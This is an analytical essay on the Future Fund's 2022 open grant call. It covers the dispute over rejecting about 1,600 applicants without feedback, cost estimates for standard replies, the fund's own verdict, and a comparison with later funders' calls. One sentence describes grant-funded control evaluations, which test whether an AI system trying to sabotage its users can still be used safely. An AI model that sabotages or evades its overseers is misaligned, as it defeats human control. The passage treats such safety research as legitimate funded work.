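The Future Fund rejected more than 1,600 applicants and told very few of them why. Beckstead published a post on the EA Forum on 10 May 2022 to answer worries about careless spending, but many of the comments were about the lack of feedback. He confirmed that the fund was giving no feedback on the vast majority of applications, and wrote that he could see how frustrating and confusing this would be, especially from a funder with so much money.

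Applicants could not learn much from the successful proposals either, because the fund had not yet published most of its grants. It did not explain its general reasons for rejecting applications until the end of June.

### The case for sending no reasons

Beckstead mainly argued that giving every applicant detailed feedback would have taken so much staff time that the fund would have achieved significantly less that year. His team was also trying to finish the open call on schedule, run the regranting program, deal with other grants, hire people and review its own progress. He thought the task would take "an innovative approach", but did not call it impossible.

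Sam Bankman-Fried called it impossible for the fund to make grants and also give most applicants much feedback. This is reasonable if feedback means advice written for each person, but it leaves out the option of making the grants and sending short explanations.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the most developed case for the fund's rejecting applicants without feedback. He argued that anyone able to write helpful feedback could spend the same hours reading more proposals or judging the existing ones better. Senior staff would have to supervise the work, and some would have to calm the roughly one applicant in a hundred who got angry. He guessed that doing feedback properly might lower an applicant's chance of a grant by 30% or 50%. He said he would rather have a 20% chance of funding without feedback than a 10% chance with it.

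His guess is plausible for personal letters. Writing 1,600 letters at 20 minutes each would take about 530 hours, and reading all 1,700 applications twice at ten minutes a reading would take about 570. A team with a fixed number of hours could therefore have read only about half as many applications if it also wrote the letters. But the fund had promised to consider everyone, so the time would probably have come from its debates over borderline cases or from its other programs.

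Linch also argued in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. He thought this was more true of longtermist grants than of grants for building the movement, both of which the Future Fund made.

### Did the fund already have the reasons?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, thought that Bankman-Fried's claim that the fund could not explain its judgements conflicted with its confidence in its own process. He argued that if the team could judge thousands of proposals on many subjects in two weeks, well enough to give away $100 million or more a year, it must have learned something about each proposal that it could pass on. He wrote that any feedback was better than none, and that even knowing whether someone had spent more than a minute on an application would help.

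Beckstead answered that the fund did not plan to give away all $100 million through this process, and that complex grants took longer than two weeks. His reply weakens Huszár's comparison but does not explain why the reviewers had no feedback to give applicants.

A better answer is that choosing the best few proposals takes less thought than explaining what is wrong with each of the others. A reviewer can give an application 3 out of 10 without working out which weakness mattered most. But a large majority of the applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and a reviewer who rejects a proposal on those grounds already knows why. Huszár's argument is therefore most convincing for the weakest applications, and less so for the 280 or so that scored well but were still rejected, often perhaps because another use of the money looked slightly better.

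Huszár proposed hiring someone, who need not be an effective altruism "superstar", to follow the team's decisions and turn its notes into feedback. Beckstead replied that an organisation's first hires affect its culture for years, and that existing staff would still have to check this person's work. Huszár later agreed with much of what Beckstead said about growing a team cautiously.

One commenter talked to other people in the same field after the deadline, found that they had all submitted much the same idea, and suggested that the fund bring such people together. Only the fund could see all the overlaps, but it had promised not to publish applications and would have needed the applicants' permission to introduce them.

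### What a silent refusal did to organisations

Tee, a forum user who advised the leaders of effective altruist projects, worried less about lost information than about the effects of giving no feedback. Tee had seen many of these leaders struggle to understand how funders made decisions and how much a project's merit counted.

Tee's most concrete example was established organisations that the fund had rejected or offered far less than they requested. Their backers then asked whether the fund doubted the project's potential, the quality of the work or the person in charge. The organisations' leaders could not answer, and Tee thought this could cause great instability. An organisation might lose a donor over a refusal that had nothing to do with its quality, for example if the fund preferred to support new things.

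Tee did not name the organisations or count them, and people who seek advice may be more troubled than most. The mechanism is still plausible, because donors often treat another funder's decision as evidence, and here they knew the decision but not the reason.

To limit the harm, Tee suggested giving some applicants more feedback than others, perhaps favouring established organisations and promising individuals whom the fund did not want to discourage. This would put the effort where a misunderstanding could do the most damage. It would also give the best explanations to people the fund already knew or admired, although the open call was meant to find people it did not know.

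Ian David Moss agreed with Tee about process and thought a dominant funder could not be as informal as Fast Grants. He wanted friendly, timely and open communication with everyone involved, and later evaluations of important grants. He thought the fund could do all of this without slowing down or spending less.

Moss's argument depends on how few alternatives applicants had. Some could still turn to Open Philanthropy or a smaller fund, and a refusal from the Future Fund mattered less to a company or university laboratory with other sources of money. But a refusal could decide whether a project went ahead if only longtermists were likely to support it.

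Peter Elam, the rejected applicant who had praised the program's speed, reminded critics that this was the team's first attempt and worried about the "emotional toll on the evaluators". If judging applications became miserable, the team might never hold another call, and future applicants would lose out. His concern is a much stronger argument against having reviewers argue with the people they rejected than against having them tick a box.

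### Quarrels and legal threats

Beckstead also feared that some applicants might post a badly worded reply from the fund on Twitter to embarrass it, or threaten to sue. The fund did not know most of the people it rejected, and most were not part of the effective altruism community. The risk was small for any one reply but substantial over thousands, and he thought this might be why many public-spirited employers and major funders gave no reasons either.

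The arithmetic supports him if the risk from each reply is independent. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious trouble, the chance that at least one of 1,600 replies would do so is 1 − 0.999^1,600, or about 80%. At 1 in 10,000, it falls to about 15%. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of the real figure, and one embarrassing post on Twitter would have harmed the fund far less than a lawsuit.

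John Maxwell had interviewed programmers for the hiring company TripleByte, which gave feedback to every candidate it interviewed, however badly they had done. He said that fears of lawsuits and public relations disasters had proved greatly exaggerated. The company had not even asked a lawyer to look at its feedback emails.

Much of each email was prewritten. For example, if Maxwell ticked a box during an interview to record that a candidate had used a debugger (a tool for finding faults in a program) poorly, the email would automatically include a paragraph on the subject, with links to useful reading. Interviewers could add their own comments.

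With prewritten text, the fund would no longer have 1,600 separate chances to phrase something badly, and a lawyer could check the few pages once. Maxwell also thought that an applicant who posted a standard reply on Twitter would get bored responses from others who had received the same words. But a mistake in a standard passage would reach every applicant who was sent it.

Giving feedback was in some ways easier for TripleByte, because its interviewers had watched each candidate work and judged similar skills every time. The Future Fund's reviewers had only a short form from someone who might be designing masks, polling academics or proving theorems. An interviewer can send a programmer a link about using a debugger, but a reviewer has no standard link to send an applicant whose theory about preventing a catastrophe seems unconvincing.

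### A few standard replies

Khorton thought the fund could begin with two or three messages. The first would tell applicants that their proposal was out of scope and link to a page describing what the fund paid for. The second would say that the proposal was in scope but the reviewers lacked confidence in a particular part, such as the founding team or the explanation of how the project would achieve its aims, and that another funder might still like the idea. Khorton was less sure about a third message, for proposals that seemed especially bad.

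The third message would be the most likely to start an argument, but it could also be the most valuable if a project might do harm. The second would have needed changing because Khorton's version invited people to reapply in a future round, but the fund had not planned one.

Applicants can learn something even from a reply that mentions no weaknesses. *4 ways to give feedback to job or grant applicants*, a post on the EA Forum, ranks kinds of feedback by how much effort they take. A prompt decision takes the least, followed by a simple fact, such as that the application was complete and within the fund's scope, then standard reasons, and finally personal comments. The post also recommends telling applicants that reviewers "did not see evidence" of a skill, since a short application may have left it out. That wording is more accurate than saying they lack the skill, and it gives them less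 to dispute.

The post's author worked for the Civil Service, which tells job applicants in advance what interviewers will assess and later sends them their scores. Tee suggested that a grant funder could similarly publish its criteria and some worked examples, then refer rejected applicants to them instead of writing new explanations.

Sending everyone the same message takes even less effort. gergo (2026), in *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)*, described sending one email of general advice to people rejected early in a hiring round for work on building up the AI safety field. Several told him they appreciated it, though those who found it useless had less reason to write back. Sending the email to 1,600 people would have taken little more effort.

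Charles He doubted that brief reasons would avoid the problems of longer ones, because applicants would learn the categories and worry too much about whether they had received a plain refusal or an invitation to revise. He thought that a refusal would not harm very strong founders, and that the most valuable grants came from relationships, which gave people other ways to get feedback. That may be true of applicants who already knew people in effective altruism, but the founders the open call was most meant to reach did not, so the fund's email might have been the only feedback they got.

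Maxwell thought the fund was setting its standards for feedback too high. He argued that applicants who get no explanation invent one, and that feedback only had to be better than their theories. Most of the theories he had heard from people rejected within effective altruism were very cynical. This is a good reply to the demand for carefully written letters, but applicants are likely to trust the fund's reason more than their own guess. If a reviewer ticked the wrong box, someone might abandon a good plan or spend months fixing the wrong part of it.

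By 13 May, the disagreement had narrowed considerably. Khorton complained that Wiblin kept arguing against long letters and ongoing correspondence when several people had asked only for prewritten categories. She regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people and had never found that it made her thinking worse. Wiblin replied that a form with the main reason "chosen from a list" was "probably fine/good". He still opposed written feedback, which he had seen people try and find a nightmare.

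### Thirteen hours, and the rest

Maxwell estimated that ticking the boxes would take 30 seconds per applicant. For 1,600 refusals, that is 48,000 seconds, or a little over 13 hours. He acknowledged that someone would first have to write the texts and would probably keep improving them. The fund would also have had to check some of the letters and deal with complaints. A fuller estimate might look like this:

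| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking the reasons | 30 seconds for each of 1,600 applicants | 13 |
| Writing the texts and getting legal advice | One person's working week | 40 |
| Checking letters before they go out | 3 minutes each for one letter in ten | 8 |
| Dealing with angry applicants | 2 hours each for 16 people | 32 |
| Total | | 93 |

The number of angry applicants comes from Wiblin's guess of one in a hundred, which may be too high for bland standard letters. The hours in the last three rows are illustrative. Even so, 93 hours is about a sixth of the roughly 570 hours of reading, or about 23 hours for each of the four people on staff at the launch. That is a real burden on a busy team, but far smaller than the loss of 30% or 50% of the grants that Wiblin wrote about.

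The estimate assumes that reviewers tick the boxes while they still remember the application. By the time of the argument in May, the fund had already rejected nearly everyone it would reject. Looking at each application again, at five minutes each, would have taken another 133 hours. Standard replies would have taken little time in March if the fund had added a list of reasons to its scoring system before the first reading.

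The estimate also doesn't account for disagreements between the two readers. One might reject a proposal for its subject and the other for its team, and someone would have to decide which reason to send. Applications that nearly succeeded may not have been rejected for any single reason.

Beckstead was most open to giving feedback to applicants who had very nearly received money. He could imagine a "semi-standardized process" for those who wanted it, and said that TripleByte's model sounded interesting. If half of the roughly 280 high-scoring applicants had asked for feedback, and each reply had taken half an hour, replying would have taken about 70 hours. These applicants could have made the best use of feedback, since a small change might have won them a grant from another funder. Wiblin also thought that helping rejected applicants improve their projects could become worthwhile if the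 fund ran short of other good things to support.

Beckstead said the team would return to the question at its next open call. After the March deadline, the Future Fund had added a note to its announcement saying that it had no plans to accept applications again and did not know whether it ever would. The fund closed that November without holding a second call.

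## The fund's verdict on the open call, and how well the evidence supports it

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had decided not to hold another open call in the next few months. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the first one had gone "somewhat worse than expected", though they still thought it was a reasonable use of money and staff time. They compared six outcomes with what they had hoped for.

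| Hoped-for outcome | The fund's grade | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic founders from neighbouring networks start projects | Worse than expected | Few such applicants, but no count |
| People in effective altruism send ambitious, unfamiliar proposals | Somewhat better | Six named applicants |
| People launch massively scalable projects | Worse | Some very large requests |
| People launch projects from the ideas list | About as expected | Two named projects and "a couple" of others |
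| The call turns up projects the fund would have missed | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere | Six biosecurity grants and one in AI |
| The call takes little staff time | Worse | About twice the time hoped for, but no hours |

### What the grades rest on

The fund published no measurable targets in February, so readers have only the team's later account of what it expected. That account is fairly credible because the team marked down its own experiment on three of the six outcomes, but some of the grades are less informative than they look.

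The team gave its best grade to ambitious proposals, but it used a low standard. It would have called the result average or slightly poor if the applications had largely duplicated those that other effective altruist funders, such as EA Funds, were getting. The fund's $100,000 minimum kept out many small requests, which made such duplication less likely.

The fund may be partly responsible for the poor grade for massively scalable projects. A project of the kind it wanted might start with $300,000 and a trial in one city, then grow to $50 million a year if the trial worked. But Beckstead and colleagues had stressed eventual size and big bets in their announcement, so applicants who asked for tens of millions at the start could reasonably have thought the fund wanted that. Its grants were much smaller: 14 of the 69 were for $500,000 or more, and those 14 averaged a little over $1 million.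 Clearer instructions might have fixed this, so the result is weak evidence that nobody had a scalable project to offer.

The grade for projects from the list is hard to dispute, because the fund never said how many it expected.

Biosecurity produced unfamiliar projects, as expected, but the published records do not fully match the fund's examples. In September 2022, a forum user called vipulnaik noticed that the fund's website listed the grant to Michael Robkin, one of the six biosecurity examples, under neither the open call nor staff-led grants. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship had disappeared from the site since the end of August. vipulnaik asked about both under the announcement, and nobody from the fund replied there. The Robkin entry may have been a filing mistake, but outsiders could not reliably tell from the website what the call had produced.

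Space governance also disappointed the fund, which got fewer interesting proposals than it had hoped for.

The team blamed the extra staff time on the number of applications, the 14-day target and long discussions of borderline cases. It called the process distracting as well as slow. Staff who have promised 1,700 people a quick answer can't easily switch to something more valuable when it comes up, and the number of hours they worked wouldn't reflect that.

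### More than twice the value per hour

The most important claim in the June update was that the fund could produce more than twice as much value for its time through its other activities. Beckstead and colleagues presented this as their "sense" and published neither the hours nor a measure of value. Their other statements suggest how they could have reached it, at least for regranting. The value of an hour of staff time is the product of two quantities:

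value per hour = value per dollar granted × dollars granted per hour

The team reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The team also thought the regrants seemed about as good as projects it funded in other ways. If regranting and the open call produced equal value per dollar, regranting produced more than twice as much value per hour of staff time.

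The fund knew how much money it had committed and could estimate its staff's hours, but it had much less evidence about value per dollar. When the update came out, the open call had been closed for about 100 days and the full regranting program had been running for about three months. Few projects had had time to produce anything, so staff were mostly judging plans and people.

The team was more cautious in its review of regranting, where it wrote that new projects and new people showed "promising signs, but too early to tell". It had already read the open call applications, so it could fairly be more definite about who had applied. But comparing the two programs' value per hour depends on what their projects go on to achieve, which was equally unknown for both.

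Dominik Peters, a commenter on the update, asked whether the claim included the hours that regrantors had spent. Nobody from the fund answered him in the thread. Those hours could make a large difference. If, for illustration, the open call took 1,000 staff hours, it granted $26,000 an hour. Regranting, at less than half the staff time per dollar, would have taken under 600 staff hours to grant $31 million. If staff spent nearly 600 hours and regrantors averaged three and a half hours on each of their 168 grants, the total would be almost 1,200 hours, or about $26,000 an hour, the same as the open call.

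Three and a half hours is not much time to find a project, talk to the people behind it and write a recommendation, especially if it includes conversations that didn't lead to a recommendation. The comparison should also count the hours outside experts spent on the open call, but they read only a small share of the applications.

Whether to count regrantors' time depends on what the comparison is for. The fund had a lot of money but only four or five staff, so it most needed to save staff time, and it could pay regrantors for theirs. Leaving out regrantors' time makes sense if the aim is to save the fund's own. Someone deciding whether other funders should copy the program would want to include it, because a regrantor may be giving up valuable work to find grants.

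Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Peters that a like-for-like comparison would be hard either way, because an open call presumably takes much more of the applicants' time. He added that an hour of an applicant's time should not count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's. Even if applicants' hours are given less weight, there are enough of them to matter. If each unsuccessful applicant spent five hours on the form, the video and the planning, the total was more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Some of that planning was probably useful to them anyway. Nobody had good figures for applicants' hours, which make the open call look worse when counted, or for regrantors' hours, which make it look better.

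The open call is also hard to compare with staff-led grants because other donors might have funded some of the staff-led projects anyway. The team granted about $73 million through staff-led grants and thought the return on its time was pretty good. But it had expected the best of these grants to largely get funded anyway, and its experience was generally consistent with that. When another donor would have paid for a project, the fund's grant mainly frees that donor's money for something else. The open call was supposed to find projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, so a fair comparison would count only what each program added. The fund reported that it would not have known about a majority of the regrant opportunities by default, but it gave no such share for the open call.

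A grant's value also depended on whether it was paid. The EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund* puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, although the fund had reported $132 million in grants and investments by June. Unpaid commitments may explain some of the difference.

Regranting therefore plausibly used staff time better, and the fund had good reason to act on that claim. The factor of two is a much less certain measure of how much good each program did.

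### Was three weeks long enough?

The fund had most wanted founders from outside effective altruism, and their absence was its clearest disappointment. In the most popular comment on the update, Locke_USA asked whether three weeks was enough for people outside these networks to develop a coherent idea the fund could support, especially if they had full-time jobs. If it was not, Locke_USA argued, the result should not change anyone's mind very much.

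To see why, suppose someone thinks able outside founders are equally likely to be common or rare. If three weeks is plenty of time, a call might turn up few of them 10% of the time when they are common and 90% of the time when they are rare. A disappointing call should then raise the probability that they are rare from 50% to 90%. But if most founders need longer, those figures might be 60% and 95%, and the same result should raise the probability only to about 61%.

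The deadline favoured people who were already working on these problems and could send what they had. According to the fund, these applicants sent most of the interesting proposals. The form was short, and someone with a clear idea could describe it in 100 words and finish the application in an evening. But the fund preferred drafts and prototypes to descriptions, so a person who first heard of it in March would have had to choose a problem, learn about it and build something by the 21st, in evenings and at weekends.

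The publicity may also have missed some of the intended audience. Minh Nguyen had connections to effective altruism and cryptocurrency, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and was applying for another fellowship at the time. But Nguyen only discovered the fund in mid-April, more than three weeks after the call had closed, through a retweet by the entrepreneur Alexis Ohanian. Nguyen thought anyone busy with a project would have been unlikely to notice it.

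One person's experience is limited evidence, and Nguyen acknowledged that the fund had still received almost 2,000 applications. Beckstead said the fund had rejected many strangers, which suggests that news of the call also spread well beyond the movement. It may still have reached people looking for grants more easily than it reached busy founders.

Applicants who were not ready in March had no later date to work towards, so a founder who needed six months to prepare had little reason to start. On 9 March, a forum user called peppersghost, who was trying to fit an application into plans for the year, asked when the next round would be. Beckstead did not know, but he told another user that there would probably be more calls, depending partly on how this one went.

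The regranting program offers some evidence that suitable outsiders existed. One regrantor told the fund that a first grant had led someone from the start-up world to create a non-profit within effective altruism. Beckstead and colleagues also reported that founders they had not known about were launching some of the larger regrant projects. These people may have needed a conversation with someone they trusted, or an offer of money for a particular plan, before changing direction. The fund did not say how many there were, so these cases do not show that such founders were common, but they make it harder to conclude from the open call that there were hardly any.

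The fund had good evidence that a three-week call, publicised mainly online, was a poor way to recruit outside founders. It had not tested a call that stayed open for six months, or one held on the same date every year.

### Following the projects it refused

Parker Whitfill proposed comparing projects just above and below the funding line to find out, years later, what the grants had achieved. This required information about refused projects because a grant's effect is the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it. If 40% of the funded projects were doing well after three years, but 35% of similar refused projects were too, the grants would have raised the share doing well by only five percentage points.

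The fund would have had to keep each application's score, contact the refused applicants again, and judge funded and refused applicants by the same standard, preferably using judges who didn't know who had received money. Because the fund had promised to keep applications private, outsiders could not have done this study without its help and probably the applicants' consent.

The small number of grants would also have made the comparison difficult. Even if 12 of 30 funded projects were doing well and only 6 of 30 refused ones were, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Thirty projects would be nearly half of the open-call grants, many of which would not have been close decisions. The fund would probably have had to combine results from several calls to get a clear answer.

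Whitfill also thought the fund could learn from the randomness in how it chose regrantors. Economists often study courts that assign cases to judges at random, because any later difference between defendants who faced strict and lenient judges is then likely to come from the judges. Regrantors found their own recipients, so the comparison is imperfect. But the fund had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, so it could have compared the two groups to learn whether giving someone a budget led to better projects.

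In June, the fund was developing a standard process for estimating the expected cost-effectiveness of its grants. This could have made its decisions more consistent, but the fund would still have needed to check later what the projects achieved. FTX's collapse made the results of such a check much harder to interpret, because a study of the 2022 grants would partly measure the effects of the funder's failure.

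Even a funder that waits for results can struggle to judge its grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reviews grants from the blog's own program. One supported a proposal for a new voting method in Seattle. The proposal failed, but a rival method that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. The review raises the question of whether this counts as a success. Another grantee, which was building software to check the designs of drug trials, had also received money from the Future Fund. It reported making its method about ten million times more computationally efficient, but it would be hard to divide the credit between the two funders.

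### What the fund would have changed

Beckstead and colleagues said that in another call they would consider spending less time on borderline applications, asking applicants to write more concretely about their work and its long-term effects, collecting more information about applicants' other funding, and relying more on outside contractors or regrantors to review proposals.

Three of these changes would mainly have saved staff time or improved decisions about the applications the fund received. Asking for concrete plans might also have produced better proposals, but it would have made a short deadline even harder for newcomers to meet. None of the four would have given outside founders more time to prepare or helped them hear about the call. The fund had identified those founders as its main disappointment, but its proposed changes were mostly meant to reduce the work involved in the process.

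### Calls in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has continued to use open calls, but in a different form. Two examples are Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), for technical AI safety research, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), for biosecurity.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | AI safety, 2025 | Biosecurity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ten broad areas of interest | 21 research areas | Four categories of work |
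| First application | Complete form, with a 100-word project description | 300 words | Up to 500 words |
| Target for first reply | Final decision on most proposals in 14 days | Two weeks | End of June, up to 50 days after the deadline |
| Next stage | None for most applicants | Full proposal, then about two months | More details, then one to two months |
| Reviewers | Generalist staff, with outside experts on most grants | Evaluators who know the chosen areas | Biosecurity team |

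Both newer calls have two stages: applicants first send a short expression of interest, and only those who pass supply detailed plans and budgets. This spares unsuitable applicants most of the work and gives reviewers less to read. The Future Fund's form was also short, but the fund tried to make final decisions from it, following up with applicants only in some cases.

The two-week target in the AI safety call is a much smaller commitment than the Future Fund's, because it covers only the first reply, which tells applicants whether the funder will look further. An applicant who took the recommended maximum of six weeks to write a full proposal could wait about four months from first application to decision. Coefficient Giving allowed itself up to 50 days after the deadline just for first replies, saying it did not know how many people would apply. The Future Fund had given 99% of its applicants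 a decision in the same number of days. It was unusually fast, and applicants who needed a quick answer had reason to miss that speed.

The newer calls are also much more specific. Open Philanthropy (2025) published a guide with eligibility criteria and example projects for each of the 21 areas. One area is control evaluations, which test whether people could still use an AI system safely if it were trying to sabotage them. Applicants in this area had to propose realistic tasks, a team that designs safeguards and a strong opposing team that tries to get around them. They could check their plans against these requirements before applying. The Future Fund's list entries were usually a single paragraph, which left applicants more freedom but made it easier to misjudge what the fund wanted.

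A narrow call may miss good ideas that the funder has not thought of. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew and were not a list of the most important ones. It would consider work outside them but gave it lower priority. In its biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving similarly put sequencing systems that look for unknown pathogens outside its core priorities, and warned that it was much less likely to fund them. The Future Fund had used such a system, the early detection center, as its example of a good project idea.

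Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was somewhat more open to newcomers. It invited researchers who had barely thought about the subject, and its grants started at about $50,000, half the Future Fund's minimum. The deadline was 15 April, but the form stayed open for another three months for people it had asked to revise and resubmit, and it accepted other late applications if they met a high bar. Like the Future Fund, it called the exercise partly an experiment, in this case to gauge demand for funding.

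The British government's AI Security Institute divided the work differently. In the first round of its Alignment Project, it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 for full applications and announced 60 grantees, so its reviewers examined fewer than two full applications for each grant. The Future Fund had between five and six high-scoring applications for every one it funded. The programs attracted different applicants, so the shortlist can't explain the whole difference, but a firm limit on the second stage is one way to reduce the time spent on close cases.

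The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the judgement among several people instead. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), "Recommenders" in three tracks could evaluate the same application, and the total recommended for an organisation included money from all three. For AI governance, Open Philanthropy told applicants that strong proposals might get money from its partner Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. A good project then has another chance if the first funder turns it down.

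Peter Elam hoped the Future Fund's greatest effect would be to inspire other large funders to simplify their applications. Neither Open Philanthropy in 2025 nor Coefficient Giving in 2026 credited the Future Fund with the design of its call, and a funder could easily think of using a short first application on its own. The only borrowing the sources record is by the Future Fund, which took its 10% cap on university overheads from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy still applied the same cap in 2025.
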